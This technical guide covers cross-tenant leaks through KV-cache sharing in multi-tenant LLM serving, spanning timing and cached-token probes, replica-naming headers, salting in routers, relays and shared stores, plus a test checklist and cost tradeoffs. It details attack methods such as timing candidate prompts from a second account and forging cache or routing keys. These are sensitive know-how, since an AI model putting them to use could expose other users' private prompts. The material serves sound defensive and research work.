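Customers of a managed service can run part of this test without access to its logs. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), a blog post by obormot, provides scripts for it. One account sends the same long prompt about every ten seconds. A second account first measures five cache hits and five misses of its own, then probes five candidate prompts padded to equal length, one of which is the first account's prompt.

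On a rented RTX 3090 running vLLM, the real 619-token prompt returned in 76 ms and the four wrong candidates in 133 to 136 ms. The margin was much wider in an earlier test with llama.cpp on a laptop, where obormot set the threshold for a hit at half the median miss time. On the vLLM server, the same rule would have set the threshold at 60 ms, half of the 120 ms median, and classified the real prompt as a miss. The real prompt could be identified only because it was faster than the other candidates, so a threshold rule from one system needs recalibrating on the next.

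The post also suggests using a fresh API key to probe the same candidate again. That doesn't help when accounts share a cache, because the copy left by the first probe is still there.

This test cannot show how routing affects exposure. Both experiments used a single server. On a service with eight replicas, even random routing would leave copies of the repeated prompt on nearly all of them within five minutes. The test would detect sharing under almost any routing policy, but it would not show how exposed a text sent only once would be. A negative result is also ambiguous without replica logs, because the provider may separate the accounts' caches or the probe may have reached a replica that had not cached the text.

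On services that report cached tokens, Sun and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with four requests. A sends a text, B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a new one. If B can read A's entry, the reported counts are zero, $h$, $h$ and zero, where $h$ is the number of reused tokens. If B cannot, they are zero, zero, $h$ and zero. If the count for A's repeat is zero, the trial is inconclusive, because the provider may never have stored the text.

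A valid trial can come back negative because of how the requests were routed, even if the customers aren't isolated from each other. On two independently operated relays, Sun and colleagues got positive results in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid trials. Three of the five open-source gateways they examined choose a new provider key for each request, so two customers share a cache only when the gateway happens to choose the same key for both. This kind of key selection may explain the low rates on the two relays, in which case they wouldn't mean that most customers are isolated.

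### What customers can see

Cached-token counts can reveal cache hits that timing does not detect. Fahey tested Groq through OpenRouter with 250 pairs of hits and misses. The timing difference between accounts came nowhere near meeting the study's strict significance threshold, but the usage field reported a cache hit in every cross-account probe. An operator whose service returns these counts should score a second rule that uses them, because that rule's advantage is close to the probability that B's probe reaches a replica that still holds the text.

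The rule should require a cached-token count close to the length of T, because common formatting or instructions can also be cached and raise the count above zero. Fahey set the threshold at 90% of the shared text. At one provider, Sun and colleagues saw a background of 128 cached tokens in addition to the 832 from the test text. An engine's metrics page can reveal the same information if tenants can reach it.

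An attacker can tell whether two requests ran on the same replica if the responses identify it. NVIDIA's guide to Dynamo's request extensions lists a `worker_id` field that does this and a `timing` field that includes time to first token and time spent in the queue, both available on request. Subtracting queue time from time to first token would remove much of the noise that hides a cache hit on a busy replica. Clients can also choose a replica with the header `x-dynamo-worker-instance-id`. An attacker with access to that header could send one probe to each replica, and round robin would then offer no protection. Setting `DYN_DISABLE_FRONTEND_NVEXT=true` turns these features off but leaves cache salts working.

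AIBrix, an open-source gateway for Kubernetes, has a session mode that reveals the replica's network address to the customer. AIBrix's *Gateway Routing* describes a response header, `x-session-id`, that contains the address in base64, which anyone can decode. The gateway sends later requests with that ID to the same address. AIBrix's documentation warns that the ID is not a security token, so a customer who knows another replica's address can probably construct an ID for it. Customers can also override the operator's routing policy by sending a `routing-strategy` header, so an operator who tests only the configured policy could miss this exposure.

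| Gateway | Replica named to the customer | Cached-token count in the gateway's own fields | Customer's control over routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | Yes, through `worker_id` | None listed, but `engine_data` passes on the engine's own metadata | Can choose a replica |
| AIBrix | Yes, in session mode; `target-pod` also names it, but the guide doesn't specify whether customers receive that header | None listed | Can choose the routing policy, filter replicas by label, or return to one by session ID |
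| llm-d | None listed | None listed | No documented customer header for choosing a replica |

llm-d's *EPP HTTP Headers Reference* lists only one response header for customers, which gives the reason a request was rejected or interrupted. But the proxy in front of llm-d could be configured to return the destination header it receives from the router, and the engine may add a cached-token count to the response body. The operator should therefore send requests through the public address with an ordinary tenant's key and inspect every header and field that comes back, including those in error messages and at the end of a streamed answer. The operator should then use the same key to send each routing header in the table, and check the replica logs to see whether it had any effect.

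## Put the tenant into both the routing key and the cache key

A salt is a tenant-specific value that an engine mixes into its cache keys. It stops a probe from hitting another tenant's cached text but doesn't change which replica receives the probe. The router chooses a replica by looking up or hashing its own key, which may be prompt text, token blocks, a tenant's name or a session ID. An operator can put the tenant into the cache key, the routing key, both or neither.

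| | Cache key ignores the tenant | Cache key includes the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| **Routing key ignores the tenant** | The router carries a probe to the victim's replica, where it hits | No cross-tenant hits, but the router may follow matches that a request cannot use, and other tenants' text can affect where it goes |
| **Routing key includes the tenant** | Tenants on different replicas miss each other's text, but tenants on the same replica can hit it | No cross-tenant hits, and affinity serves each tenant's own repeats |

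Sun and Xiao ran their multi-replica tests with the tenant in neither key.

### The tenant only in the routing key

A router can give each tenant a fixed replica, for example by hashing the tenant's ID. If 100 tenants are spread across eight replicas this way, each shares a replica with about 12 others, and they can get cache hits on each other's text because the cache key doesn't separate tenants.

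An attacker's account has a one-in-eight chance of landing on the victim's replica, the same as a single probe under random routing. But the placement lasts until the fleet changes, so an attacker who lands there can test everything the victim sends. With eight accounts, the chance that at least one shares the victim's replica is 66%. The attacker can use private texts to find out which accounts share a replica, then probe from only one account per replica.

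Sun and colleagues tested changing only the routing key, sending requests to OpenAI through the open-source relay NewAPI. When two customers' requests carried the same key, or one customer forged the other's, there were cross-customer cache hits in all three trials. When the relay derived the key from the customer's identity and overwrote whatever the client sent, there were no cross-customer hits in three trials, and customers still hit their own cached text.

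Three trials can't show that the key isolates customers, because three misses in a row would happen 42% of the time if the key only spread customers at random over four machines. Sun and colleagues don't treat the key as access control, and Fahey calls it a routing hint, because two customers can still be routed to the same server when the number of servers is finite. According to OpenAI's guide, the key has a different purpose starting with GPT-5.6, so the result may not apply to newer models.

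Fahey may have observed this kind of partial separation on OpenRouter. Only 4.8% of cross-account probes to OpenAI hit the cache, although repeats from the same account usually did. A router that tends to send different accounts to different machines would produce that pattern, but Fahey did not isolate the cause.

### The tenant only in the cache key

Turning on vLLM's salt stops cross-tenant cache hits. But if the operator leaves a cache-aware router unchanged and its index ignores salts, the router still counts other tenants' text as a match.

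Suppose tenant B has cached the first 2,000 tokens of its next prompt on one replica, and tenant A has cached 2,500 tokens of the same text on another. A router that follows the longest match sends B's request to A's replica. That replica can't use A's cache for B, so it has to recompute the 2,000 tokens B could have reused.

The false match also distorts the router's estimate of load. Under llm-d's default rule, a 4,000-token prompt with a 99% match adds only 40 tokens to a replica's expected work. If the match belongs to another tenant, the replica has to process all 4,000. The router would count ten such requests as 400 tokens, but the replica would need about 2.5 seconds to process all 40,000 at llm-d's default rate, so the saturation override would start too late.

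### Router history as a channel

Even with salted caches, one tenant's text can still determine where another tenant's request goes. In the four-replica example from the section on routing rules, llm-d's rule sent the probe to replica B at low load because B had processed the victim's 560 tokens as well as the shared instructions. If the index ignores salts, the rule still scores B higher for those tokens, even though the probe can't reuse them.

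If the victim never sent them, B's score rises from 740 to 1,300, above A's 1,000, and the probe goes to A. The probe misses the cache in both cases, but its destination depends on what the victim wrote.

To use this, an attacker must find out which replica received the probe. Some gateways include the replica's name in the response. Otherwise, the attacker could keep a private text cached on each replica and time a short request to each one just after the probe. The cache miss makes this easier, because a probe of about 4,000 uncached tokens occupies an L40S for roughly 300 ms and delays requests queued behind it.

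The attacker also has to know where the probe would have gone without the victim's text. Suppose they can predict that exactly, but the victim's replica is equally likely to be any of the $N$. They answer "sent" whenever the probe lands somewhere other than predicted. If the victim did send the text, the probe lands on the predicted replica only by coincidence, with probability $1/N$, so the advantage is

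$$1 - \frac{1}{N},$$

or 0.75 on four replicas. If the router instead places unmatched requests at random and the attacker doesn't know the victim's replica, a single placement reveals nothing. Repeating the probe helps little, because the router now has a record of the attacker's copy too.

These figures follow only from the routing rules, because nobody has published a measurement of this channel. The router's record of a prompt could also outlast the cached text. Ray's older router never removes entries by default, so a victim's prompt could still affect where the router sends probes long after the engine discarded it.

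Sun and Xiao prove that if an attacker can barely tell whether a text is cached, they can learn little more by comparing candidates of equal length. The proof covers services that read content only through cache lookups, and explicitly excludes content-hash routing, content filters and semantic caches. It also doesn't cover a router that keeps its own tree of prompts, so even if a test shows that an attacker can barely detect cache hits, that doesn't limit what they can learn from the router.

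With a stateless hash, the destination depends on the request itself, the list of replicas and sometimes their load, so whether a victim sent the same text earlier doesn't affect where an attacker's probe goes. A weaker leak remains if the hash covers private text, because that text determines which replica handles the victim's request. An attacker who noticed the work arriving at one of eight replicas could rule out about seven-eighths of the candidate texts. Hashing a tenant or session ID instead of the text avoids this leak.

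### Does the salt reach the router's index?

The major projects' routing documentation does not describe a salt in the index used for cache matching. The code may still include one, so an operator should search the installed version for `cache_salt` and then test that version.

| Router | What its index contains | What the documentation indicates about salts |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang gateway, April 2026 | Prompt text or token IDs it has sent | Not mentioned |
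| SGLang router, November 2026 | Prefixes that engines report | Not mentioned |
| Production stack, "prefixaware" | Earlier prompts | Not mentioned |
| Production stack, "kvaware" | Cache contents, through LMCache | Not mentioned; LMCache's own key omitted the salt in an audited version |
| llm-d, approximate | Hashes of blocks estimated from characters | Not mentioned |
| llm-d, precise | Token blocks, adapter names, image and audio hashes | Not among the listed parts of the key |
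| Dynamo, "kv" mode | Token blocks that engines report, or predictions | An experimental option adds a salt to load tracking, not to the cache lookup |
| Ray prefix router | Text sent to each replica | Not mentioned |

Routers that store plain text would probably merge all tenants' entries, because a salt in a separate request field wouldn't appear in the stored text. Ray's tree, for example, holds request strings, as Anyscale notes.

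Routers that receive reports from engines can mishandle the salt in two ways. According to llm-d's *KV-Cache Indexer*, the precise index calculates its own keys from the tokens, adapter names and image hashes in each report. If the index drops the salt, tenants' entries merge. If it keeps the salt from the reports but leaves it out when looking up a new request, salted requests match nothing, not even the tenant's own text. The router then chooses by load alone, which is safe but wastes the cache.

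A quick test can fail to reveal that second fault. With speculative indexing on, llm-d keeps provisional entries for two seconds by default, so an immediately repeated request would return to the right replica even if the engine's reports never match. The test therefore needs to wait more than two seconds before repeating the request. It should also start without salts, because a wrong block size or tokenizer causes similar misses. llm-d requires the router's block size to equal the engine's, which is 64 tokens in its example rather than vLLM's usual 16. llm-d installs this router through the Gateway API Inference Extension, and other routers that work with that standard need the same check.

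According to NVIDIA, setting `--router-kv-overlap-score-credit` to 0 makes Dynamo's router ignore prefix caches and skip the local index. That would remove the history channel along with cache affinity. NVIDIA also documents that, in the May 2026 edition, clients can change the weight of cache overlap for a single request through `nvext.agent_hints`. An attacker could use that field to give a matching replica more weight and make the probe harder to divert, so the gateway should remove the field from client requests.

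The production stack's "kvaware" mode depends on LMCache, which can serve stored text as well as report it. Turning on the mode could therefore bring back the cross-tenant hits that vLLM's salt had stopped.

An operator can often add the tenant to the routing key without changing the router's code, by using a session mode such as Ray's consistent hashing. If the gateway computes the session ID from the tenant and the conversation, and discards any ID the client sends, the router doesn't need a shared record of text. Requests in the same conversation then go to the same replica, and salted caches prevent hits between tenants that share it.

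Even with the tenant in both keys, other tenants still affect a request through the load they create. Sun and Xiao conclude that a system with per-account salts leaks nothing about the victim's text if the victim's output lengths are fixed and later requests don't depend on the content of the answers. For this to hold in a service with many replicas, the router must also not read other tenants' text.

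### Relays that merge their customers

Salting works only if the engine receives the tenant's identity, and relays that pool customers under one credential don't pass it on. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept an isolation key from the layer that identifies tenants, whether those tenants are companies, teams or individual users.

Fahey found cross-account sharing through OpenRouter's pooled credentials at all three providers tested (OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks). The sharing disappeared at all three when customers supplied their own provider keys.

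Relays can't always get enough separate cache domains. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI doesn't sell additional organizations through self-service. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it separates caches only by organization. A relay with one Anthropic organization and more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

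A relay can also lose the tenant's identity when it forwards a request. In one build of the relay Sub2API, Sun and colleagues found that the general OpenAI adapter passed on a cache key that two customers shared, and their requests hit each other's cached text. The Grok adapter in the same build derived a separate key for each customer, and the cross-customer hits stopped. LiteLLM's chat adapter dropped the cache key field. When the researchers chained two relays, the inner relay could overwrite the outer relay's customer value and restore the sharing.

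Retries can also bypass the boundary between tenants. NewAPI moves down its priority levels when a request fails, so an operator who separates customers by priority can lose that separation during an outage. To test this, Sun and colleagues configured five gateways with exclusive credentials and made one customer's credential return errors. None of the gateways fell back to the other customer's credential.

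Their recommended identifier is a keyed hash that the relay calculates from the authenticated customer:

$$\text{namespace} = \text{first 128 bits of } \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{customer, model, deployment, policy version}).$$

$K$ is a secret that customers never see. The relay has to ignore any value the client supplies, because a customer who supplies another's value can share that customer's cache. Some hosted services, including W&B, accept the salt from customers. An unguessable salt can protect the customer who sends it, but if the operator relies on customers to choose one, those who don't will still share a cache.

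### Shared cache layers that drop the salt

Many services add a shared store so that one replica can reuse text processed by another. The engine checks its own cache first, then the store if it finds no match. A connector between the engine and the store calculates the key for the store.

In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited three connectors for vLLM: LMCache, vLLM's filesystem store and its Mooncake integration. None received the salt. In tests with vLLM 0.9.2, both LMCache and the filesystem store served text from a victim's salted request to requests with a different salt or no salt. They checked Mooncake only by reading its source code.

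They then tested the leak as an attack, with the victim and attacker on different replicas. The attacker timed a list of candidate prompts and always picked the right one when the list had up to ten. With 100 candidates, the attacker succeeded 93% of the time. Heavy load on the store hid the timing difference, while a faster connection to the store widened it.

As with any shared store, the attacker doesn't need to be on the same replica as the victim, so giving each tenant a separate replica wouldn't help. The engine's salt even ensures that the attacker's probe reaches the store, because the salt makes the probe miss the local cache, which triggers a lookup in the store.

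Whether a stack has this fault depends on its version. In Song and colleagues' test, SGLang 0.5.8.post1 reused 1,024 tokens between requests with different salts, while 0.5.20 kept salted requests separate in both the local cache and the shared store.

Fixing a connector in vLLM requires adding the salt in both the scheduler, which looks up text in the store, and the worker process, which writes it. If only one of them adds the salt, their keys never match and tenants silently lose reuse of their own cached text. When Song and colleagues added it to both, reuse across salts fell from 672 tokens to zero, while reuse with the same salt stayed at 656. Until a connector is fixed, an operator can turn off the shared store or give each tenant a separate one.

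### Salting after a shared template

To keep public instructions shared, Addagada proposes adding the salt where the prompts diverge instead of in the first block. Blocks before the boundary keep their ordinary keys. At the first private block, $k$, the key becomes

$$h_k = H(\sigma \,\|\, h_{k-1},\ \text{tokens}_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the tenant's salt. The chaining of keys keeps the rest of the prompt private too. A cache-aware router can still send requests to replicas that hold the template.

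The boundary between shared and salted tokens must fall at the start of a block. With 16-token blocks, a 3,400-token template fills 212 blocks and half of another. The operator should salt from the start of that half-filled block, sharing 3,392 tokens and recomputing the other eight. Sharing the whole block would let another tenant confirm guesses about the first eight private tokens.

For a 2,000-token template and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates from earlier measurements, without testing it, that this keeps 92.8% of the time saved by full sharing. Sun and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations behind public agent prompts and calculated that the split raised token costs by 1.7 to 2.5% over full sharing, while separating everything raised them to 2.29 to 3.14 times the full-sharing cost.

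vLLM puts its salt only in the first block, so salting later requires a change to the engine. The idea is not new to the project. In a 2025 proposal on GitHub, the contributor dr75 compared a single salt with several barriers inside a prompt, which could let users share a document while protecting their questions.

The router's index needs the same boundary. If it treats the whole prompt as shared, one tenant's private text can still affect where another tenant's probe is routed. In the earlier example, the victim's 560 tokens would still move the probe from A to B. With the boundary, the index counts only the instructions as a match on both replicas, so the probe goes to A whether or not the victim sent the text.

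Anyone can still test whether somebody has recently used the template. This reveals little if the template is widely published, but if only one company uses it, the test can show when that company is active. If the template has different versions for different products or languages, the test can also show which version somebody used.

Retrieved documents shouldn't go in the shared part just because they are public. A cache hit on one gives a clue to the user's question, as in Sun and Xiao's test with Wikipedia passages. Sun and colleagues share only fixed templates that the operator has registered, and treat retrieved text, tool output, memory and user-specific instructions as private.

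Many agent prompts have a long section that can be shared under that rule. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public prompts from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Fifteen contained no values filled in at run time, such as a date or folder name, and in the other two the first such value appeared more than 98% of the way through the prompt.

### The order of configuration

The tenant should be added to the cache key before the routing key, because this stops cross-tenant hits no matter which server receives the request. The checks below use test accounts, fresh random texts and the four-request method from the previous section.

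1. **Define the tenant.** Choose the smallest group whose members may see each other's text, and list every route by which its requests reach an engine, including relays, streaming and alternative API formats. Send requests from two tenants through each route and confirm in the logs that different identities arrive.

2. **Create the salt at a trusted gateway.** Derive it from the authenticated tenant, overwrite the client's value and reject requests without an identity. Have tenant B copy A's salt into a request for A's text, which must still miss. Then send a request with no identity, which the gateway must refuse.

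3. **Turn on salting in the engine, with shared stores off.** Pin both tenants to one replica. A sends a text, B sends the same text, and A repeats it. B's request must reuse none of the text, while A's repeat must reuse it.

4. **Add the shared store.** Use a text longer than the store's minimum chunk, which was 128 tokens in Song and colleagues' LMCache tests. A sends it on one replica, then both tenants request it on another. B must reuse nothing. Then restart the second replica to empty its local cache and have A repeat the text, which must load from the store.

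5. **Put the tenant into the routing key.** Use either a salted index or a session ID from the gateway. Over several dozen trials at the same load, send one of A's texts and an unrelated text from B's account. Both should reach A's replica about equally often. A's own repeats should return there while it has room, even after a pause longer than any provisional entry lasts.

6. **Share templates only if the service needs it.** Send the same template from both tenants with identical private text after it. B should reuse the template's full blocks and nothing beyond them. Repeat the placement check from step 5 with the template in front of both texts.

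7. **Test failures and upgrades.** Make one tenant's normal route return errors, and confirm that retries keep the same salt and never use another tenant's credential. Run the whole set again after any change to the engine, store, router or relay.

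## Compare what each routing choice costs and what it leaks

Putting the tenant into both keys stops tenants from reusing each other's text and limits how freely their requests can be routed to wherever the load is lowest. How much this matters depends on how much speed a service gains from affinity and how much of that gain comes from text that other tenants sent.

### What affinity is worth

SGLang introduced its cache-aware router in December 2024. In the launch test, the hit rate rose from 20% to 75% and throughput from 82,665 to 158,596 tokens per second, a factor of 1.9. According to the SGLang Team's *SGLang v0.4* (2024), the requests fell into perfectly balanced groups that each shared a long prefix. This workload is close to the best case for affinity, because no group overloads its replica.

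In later tests, the gain depended strongly on the workload. In 2026, Mitra and colleagues compared llm-d's rules with round robin on eight or ten replicas of Qwen3-32B. The table gives each method's throughput at the highest load it could carry before performance broke down.

| Workload | llm-d (tokens per second) | Round robin (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 46,000 input | 16,000 input | 2.9 |
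| Repeated prompts | 90,000 input | 45,000 input | 2.0 |
| Long reasoning | 7,000 output | 6,800 output | 1.03 |

The reasoning requests had prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000, so there was little prefill for a cache to save.

Cache hits probably explain only part of the 2.9-fold gain on code generation. With many conversations running at once, the replicas ran out of cache memory and the hit rate collapsed under every routing rule, yet llm-d stayed ahead. The conversations began with 3,000 to 100,000 tokens, and round robin doesn't account for such differences, so balancing load by the number of waiting tokens may have helped as much as affinity did.

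The repeated prompts come from an earlier llm-d benchmark. Ayoub, Harnik and colleagues describe it in *KV-Cache Wins You Can See*, where they tested four routers on eight replicas. The router with reported state delivered 8,730 output tokens per second, and the one with remembered state delivered 6,944. Random routing and routing by load alone each delivered 4,429. The 90th-percentile time to first token was 0.5 seconds with reported state and over 90 seconds with the two routers that ignored the cache. That gap is mostly due to overload, since those two could not keep up with the request rate and their queues kept growing.

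Cheng (2026), in *CacheRoute*, tested affinity at Meta on 30 replicas of Llama-3.3-70B, each with two H100 GPUs. The requests were synthetic, but the request rate for each business followed telemetry from a live service. CacheRoute plans ahead by assigning the busiest businesses to replicas according to their expected traffic, and it keeps them there until the next plan.

With 128 active businesses, CacheRoute raised the hit rate to 93.2%, from 64.1% with power of two choices. The fleet could handle 176 requests per second instead of 42 while keeping the 99th percentile of the time to first token under 3.5 seconds. This 4.2-fold increase is a rough estimate because the 42 has an error margin of 20. With 256 active businesses, CacheRoute's capacity fell to 80 requests per second.

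Simply hashing each business to a fixed replica did much worse. The hit rate reached 87.3%, but the fleet could handle only 30 requests per second because busy businesses overloaded their replicas. An operator who includes the tenant in the routing key therefore has to monitor how load is distributed across replicas.

Affinity can also reduce capacity. In two of Cheng's tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised the hit rate only from about 1% to about 10%. Capacity fell by a third to a half in one test and stayed the same in the other. Cheng advises replaying traffic under both routers before turning affinity on.

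### How much of the reuse crosses tenants

In most of these tests, the reused text came from the same tenant. Every conversation in the code-generation workload had its own system prompt, so all hits came from earlier turns of the same conversation. Per-tenant salts should eliminate almost no cache hits there, because all turns of a conversation carry the same salt. This is an inference from the workload's design, since nobody has published a run with salts.

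The choice of who counts as a tenant can matter far more than the choice to use salts. The repeated prompts simulate 150 business customers, each with a 6,000-token context that five employees share. A salt for each customer would keep all of that sharing, and the contexts and the employees' 1,200-token questions would take up 1.8 million tokens, or 73% of the fleet's cache. If each employee had a separate salt, the cache would need a copy of the context for every employee, which would raise the total to 5.4 million tokens, more than twice what the fleet can hold.

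Ayoub and colleagues point out that routing the same benchmark's 750 sessions separately would scatter users from the same customer across replicas and lose most of the cache reuse. Routing by customer would keep those users together.

Affinity can reduce the number of duplicate cache entries that salts create. In Cheng's workload, all businesses share a template, which every replica soon has in its cache. With salts, each business would need its own copy. A replica needs only four or five copies if each of the 128 businesses stays on one of 30 replicas, but it eventually needs all 128 if requests can go to any replica.

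Traces from real services mostly support this. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, analyzed Alibaba Cloud traffic from December 2024 and February 2025, with anonymous user IDs. With unlimited cache memory, 62% of blocks would have been hits in a consumer service and 54% in a business service called by programs. Hits between users were rare in both, though the study shows this only in a heat map and gives no percentage. In the business service, 97% of hits came from single requests outside any conversation, but these were mostly programs resending their own instructions.

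Coding agents reuse and share more of their prompt tokens. For *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded two hours of traffic on two Alibaba clusters in May 2026 and found that over 80% of prompt tokens were reusable. About 67% of the reuse came from the same session, and 18 to 20% came from system prompts that the agent software puts at the start of every session. Much of the rest came from agents that start sub-agents with a copy of their own context.

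In the trace with 82% reuse, this means about 55 of every 100 prompt tokens are reused from the same session, 15 or 16 from system prompts, and 11 or 12 from other sessions. If the sub-agents' sessions belong to the same tenant as their parents, the system prompts' share is roughly an upper limit on the reuse that requires sharing between tenants. The true figure is lower, because a developer who opens a second session can reuse the system prompt from the first.

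*KVCompass* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that in six production traces, 96 to 100% of shared-prefix reuse involved users in more than one region. But the traces contain no locations, so the paper assigned each session one of 16 regions at random, weighted by population. Two sessions from one customer could therefore count as users in different regions, and a prefix shared by a few dozen sessions will almost certainly span several regions. The analysis also covers only the first request of each session, which excludes reuse within a conversation.

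The evidence for sharing a cache between tenants is stronger for services where short private chats follow a long public prompt. When Sun and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations behind agent prompts, keeping all cached content separate more than doubled token costs. Pennas and colleagues also cite earlier measurements in which up to 30% of prefix reuse occurred between users, depending on the dataset. Operators should measure how much reuse occurs within and between tenants in their own logs by checking whether the same tenant had already sent each reused block.

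### The same 100 tokens under different policies

Suppose that, averaged over many requests, 60 of every 100 prompt tokens repeat text that the same tenant has sent, 15 repeat text that only other tenants have sent, and 25 are new. The figures are averages because a single request can reuse only an unbroken run of tokens from the start of its prompt.

- With a shared cache and perfect affinity, the service computes only the 25 new tokens.
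- With per-tenant salts and perfect affinity, it computes 40.
- With a shared cache and round robin over eight replicas, it computes about 91 if one earlier copy of each text exists, because a request finds that copy only one time in eight and saves 75/8 ≈ 9 tokens on average.

In this example, salting increases prefill work by 60%, while replacing affinity with round robin increases it by more than 260%. The gap narrows when text is repeated often. If random routing has already handled eight requests with each text, about two-thirds of the replicas hold a copy and the service computes about 51 tokens, but the extra copies use memory.

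### Spreading requests as a defense

Round robin is a poor tradeoff because it dilutes honest tenants' savings by the same factor as a single probe's advantage. In the example with eight replicas, the advantage drops from 0.98 to about 0.12, and the average saving drops from 75 tokens to 9.

Of those 75 tokens of lost saving, 60 came from the tenant's own text, so reusing them was harmless. Salts lose only the 15 that crossed tenants. Salts also protect against an attacker who sends one probe to each replica, while round robin does not.

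A router can also mix affinity with chance. Suppose it sends a share $e$ of requests to a replica picked at random from all $N$ in the fleet, and the rest to the replica that holds the text. The probability of co-location is then

$$\pi = 1 - e\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Scattering 10% of requests over eight replicas leaves $\pi$ at 0.91. The router has to scatter 57% of requests to lower $\pi$ to 0.5, which halves honest users' savings on text with a single copy.

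Random choice among the replicas that match well should take less computation, since every candidate has something useful in its cache. It offers some protection if many replicas hold a common template and the private part is short. For a long private text, often only the victim's replica matches well enough to be a candidate, so the router sends the request there.

On code generation, the 90th-percentile time to first token for llm-d's variant with a weighted random draw was within about 10 seconds of the standard rule's, but on repeated prompts the variant could not sustain the loads that the standard rule handled. The variant also uses a trained model to predict delays and moves requests off warm replicas sooner, so Mitra and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the random draw.

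An operator could instead lower the load at which the router leaves a warm replica. This helps control delays, but too low a limit can cause constant eviction across the fleet, and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour, when load stays below the limit.

Caching text for less time may be a better use of the same effort. In the coding-agent traces, about 90% of reuse occurred within roughly 100 seconds of the previous use, so a retention limit of a few minutes should preserve most of the reuse while giving an attacker much less time to probe. An attacker who probes right after the victim's request would still succeed. Nobody has tested such a limit as a defense.

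### Separate replicas or one shared pool

Giving each tenant separate replicas removes the shared cache and the shared queue. As long as the replicas don't fetch text from a common store, a tenant no longer sees speedups from another tenant's text or delays from another tenant's load. Each tenant still reuses its own text, so the example still computes 40 tokens out of 100.

Giving each tenant separate replicas leaves hardware idle. Cheng's telemetry covered 128,824 businesses, none with more than 0.3% of the traffic. On a fleet of 30 replicas, a tenant needs about 3.3% of the traffic to keep one replica as busy as the average, more than ten times the largest business's share. Separate replicas suit a few large customers, or customers whose contracts require them.

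Any replica can fetch cached prefixes from a shared pool, usually from ordinary server memory over a fast network, so the router can assign requests by load alone and still use the cache.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested three routers on 32 replicas of a 30-billion-parameter model with a large pool. A router that used only load to choose a replica reused about 76% of prompt tokens, as much as Alibaba's cache-aware router. Only 9% of prompt tokens came from the chosen replica's own memory, compared with 69% under the cache-aware router. The load-only router's throughput while meeting the delay limits was within 7% of the best of the three.

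Placement mattered more for a larger model. On eight replicas of a 235-billion-parameter model, the load-only router delivered 34% less throughput than Wang, Lin and colleagues' proposed router, SMetric, at the load where SMetric did best, and 23% less when each router ran at its own best load. Fetching text from the pool takes time and network capacity, and the larger model put more pressure on both.

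SMetric spreads new sessions by load and sends later turns to the replica with the longest match, unless that replica would miss its deadline. Clients send no session ID, so SMetric identifies a later turn by the earlier messages in the request. An attacker can write those messages too, so under the documented rule, SMetric would treat a probe containing a victim's conversation and one new turn as that conversation's next request and send it to the victim's replica.

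When replicas share an unsalted cache pool, it hardly matters which replica a probe reaches, because it can hit from any of them. The extra time to fetch text from the pool could make hits harder to detect, and Sun and Xiao have not measured their attack on a pool. However, Song and colleagues' attack did work through a shared store.

A salted pool looks much better. Each tenant can reuse its own text on any replica, so load-only routing computes about 40 tokens in the example, although it loads most of the reused text from the pool. The router needs no index of anyone's text, which also removes the leak through router history. Fetching would reduce throughput, perhaps by 7% to 34% if the results above carry over. Those tests used no salts, but salts should change the results little because most of the reuse came from within sessions. The design works only if the store keeps the salt.

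### Why a benefit from other tenants' text is a signal

Operators might still hope for a mechanism that shares text between tenants, keeps the speed and hides the hits. Sun and Xiao prove a limit on this, which they call Theorem 3. Suppose a service guarantees that no tenant within the usual rate limits can detect whether another account sent a given text with a one-shot advantage above $\varepsilon$. Let $k$ be the number of other accounts that send or hold the text, and let $R$ be the range of the benefit under consideration, for example one second if the delay can vary between zero and one second. Then

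$$\text{average benefit from the others' copies} \le R\,k\,\varepsilon.$$

The proof applies the limit on what an attacker can notice to the honest tenant, who also has an ordinary account. Replacing the text with random tokens in one other account's requests changes what the tenant observes by at most $\varepsilon$. Doing the same for the remaining accounts brings the total change to at most $k\varepsilon$. Nobody else has then sent the text, so the tenant receives exactly the service they would get without sharing.

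If delays are at most one second and one other account has sent the text, a service that limits the advantage to 0.01 can save the tenant at most 10 ms on average. A hit on 1,024 tokens saves about 68 ms on the L40S GPU in Sun and Xiao's tests, so the service would have to allow an advantage of at least 0.068 to give the tenant that whole saving.

When a hundred accounts use a template, the same limit of 0.01 allows a gain of one second, so it rules nothing out. Widely used text can bring a visible benefit while revealing little about any one account. With zero leakage, there is no benefit, no matter how many accounts use the text.

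The theorem has several premises:

- The tenant who benefits is within the attacker's rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could reserve the benefit for larger customers and hide it from everyone else.
- The accounts whose text is shared meet the conditions under which salts leak nothing: fixed output lengths, and later requests that don't depend on the content of the answers.
- The leakage limit holds for all possible traffic, including an otherwise idle service. A defense that works only under heavy load doesn't qualify.

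Sun and Xiao's definition of a mechanism includes the router, so the limit applies to every routing rule. The limit does not affect what a tenant saves by reusing its own text.

The provider can still save computation on text that tenants share. Sun and Xiao describe an engine that skips cached work but holds each answer until a simulated scheduler without cross-tenant hits would have finished it. Tenants get no speedup from cross-tenant hits, but the provider gets idle accelerator time. The proof covers a single replica and requires exact release times. It also requires that answers not depend on which other requests are processed in the same step, which vLLM 0.26 does not guarantee.

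### Sharing only some of the text

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, restricts sharing of cached text once a second user has reused it. The system records the owner of each cached block. When another user's request matches a block, the engine reuses the block and flags it. Later users can reuse cached text up to the flagged block, but beyond it they can reuse only their own blocks.

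Suppose User 1 sends a template followed by a name, and User 2 sends the template with a different name. User 2's request reuses the cached template, and the engine flags the template's last block. When User 3 tries the template with User 1's name, reuse stops at the end of the template. The engine computes the rest, and User 3 learns nothing from the delay.

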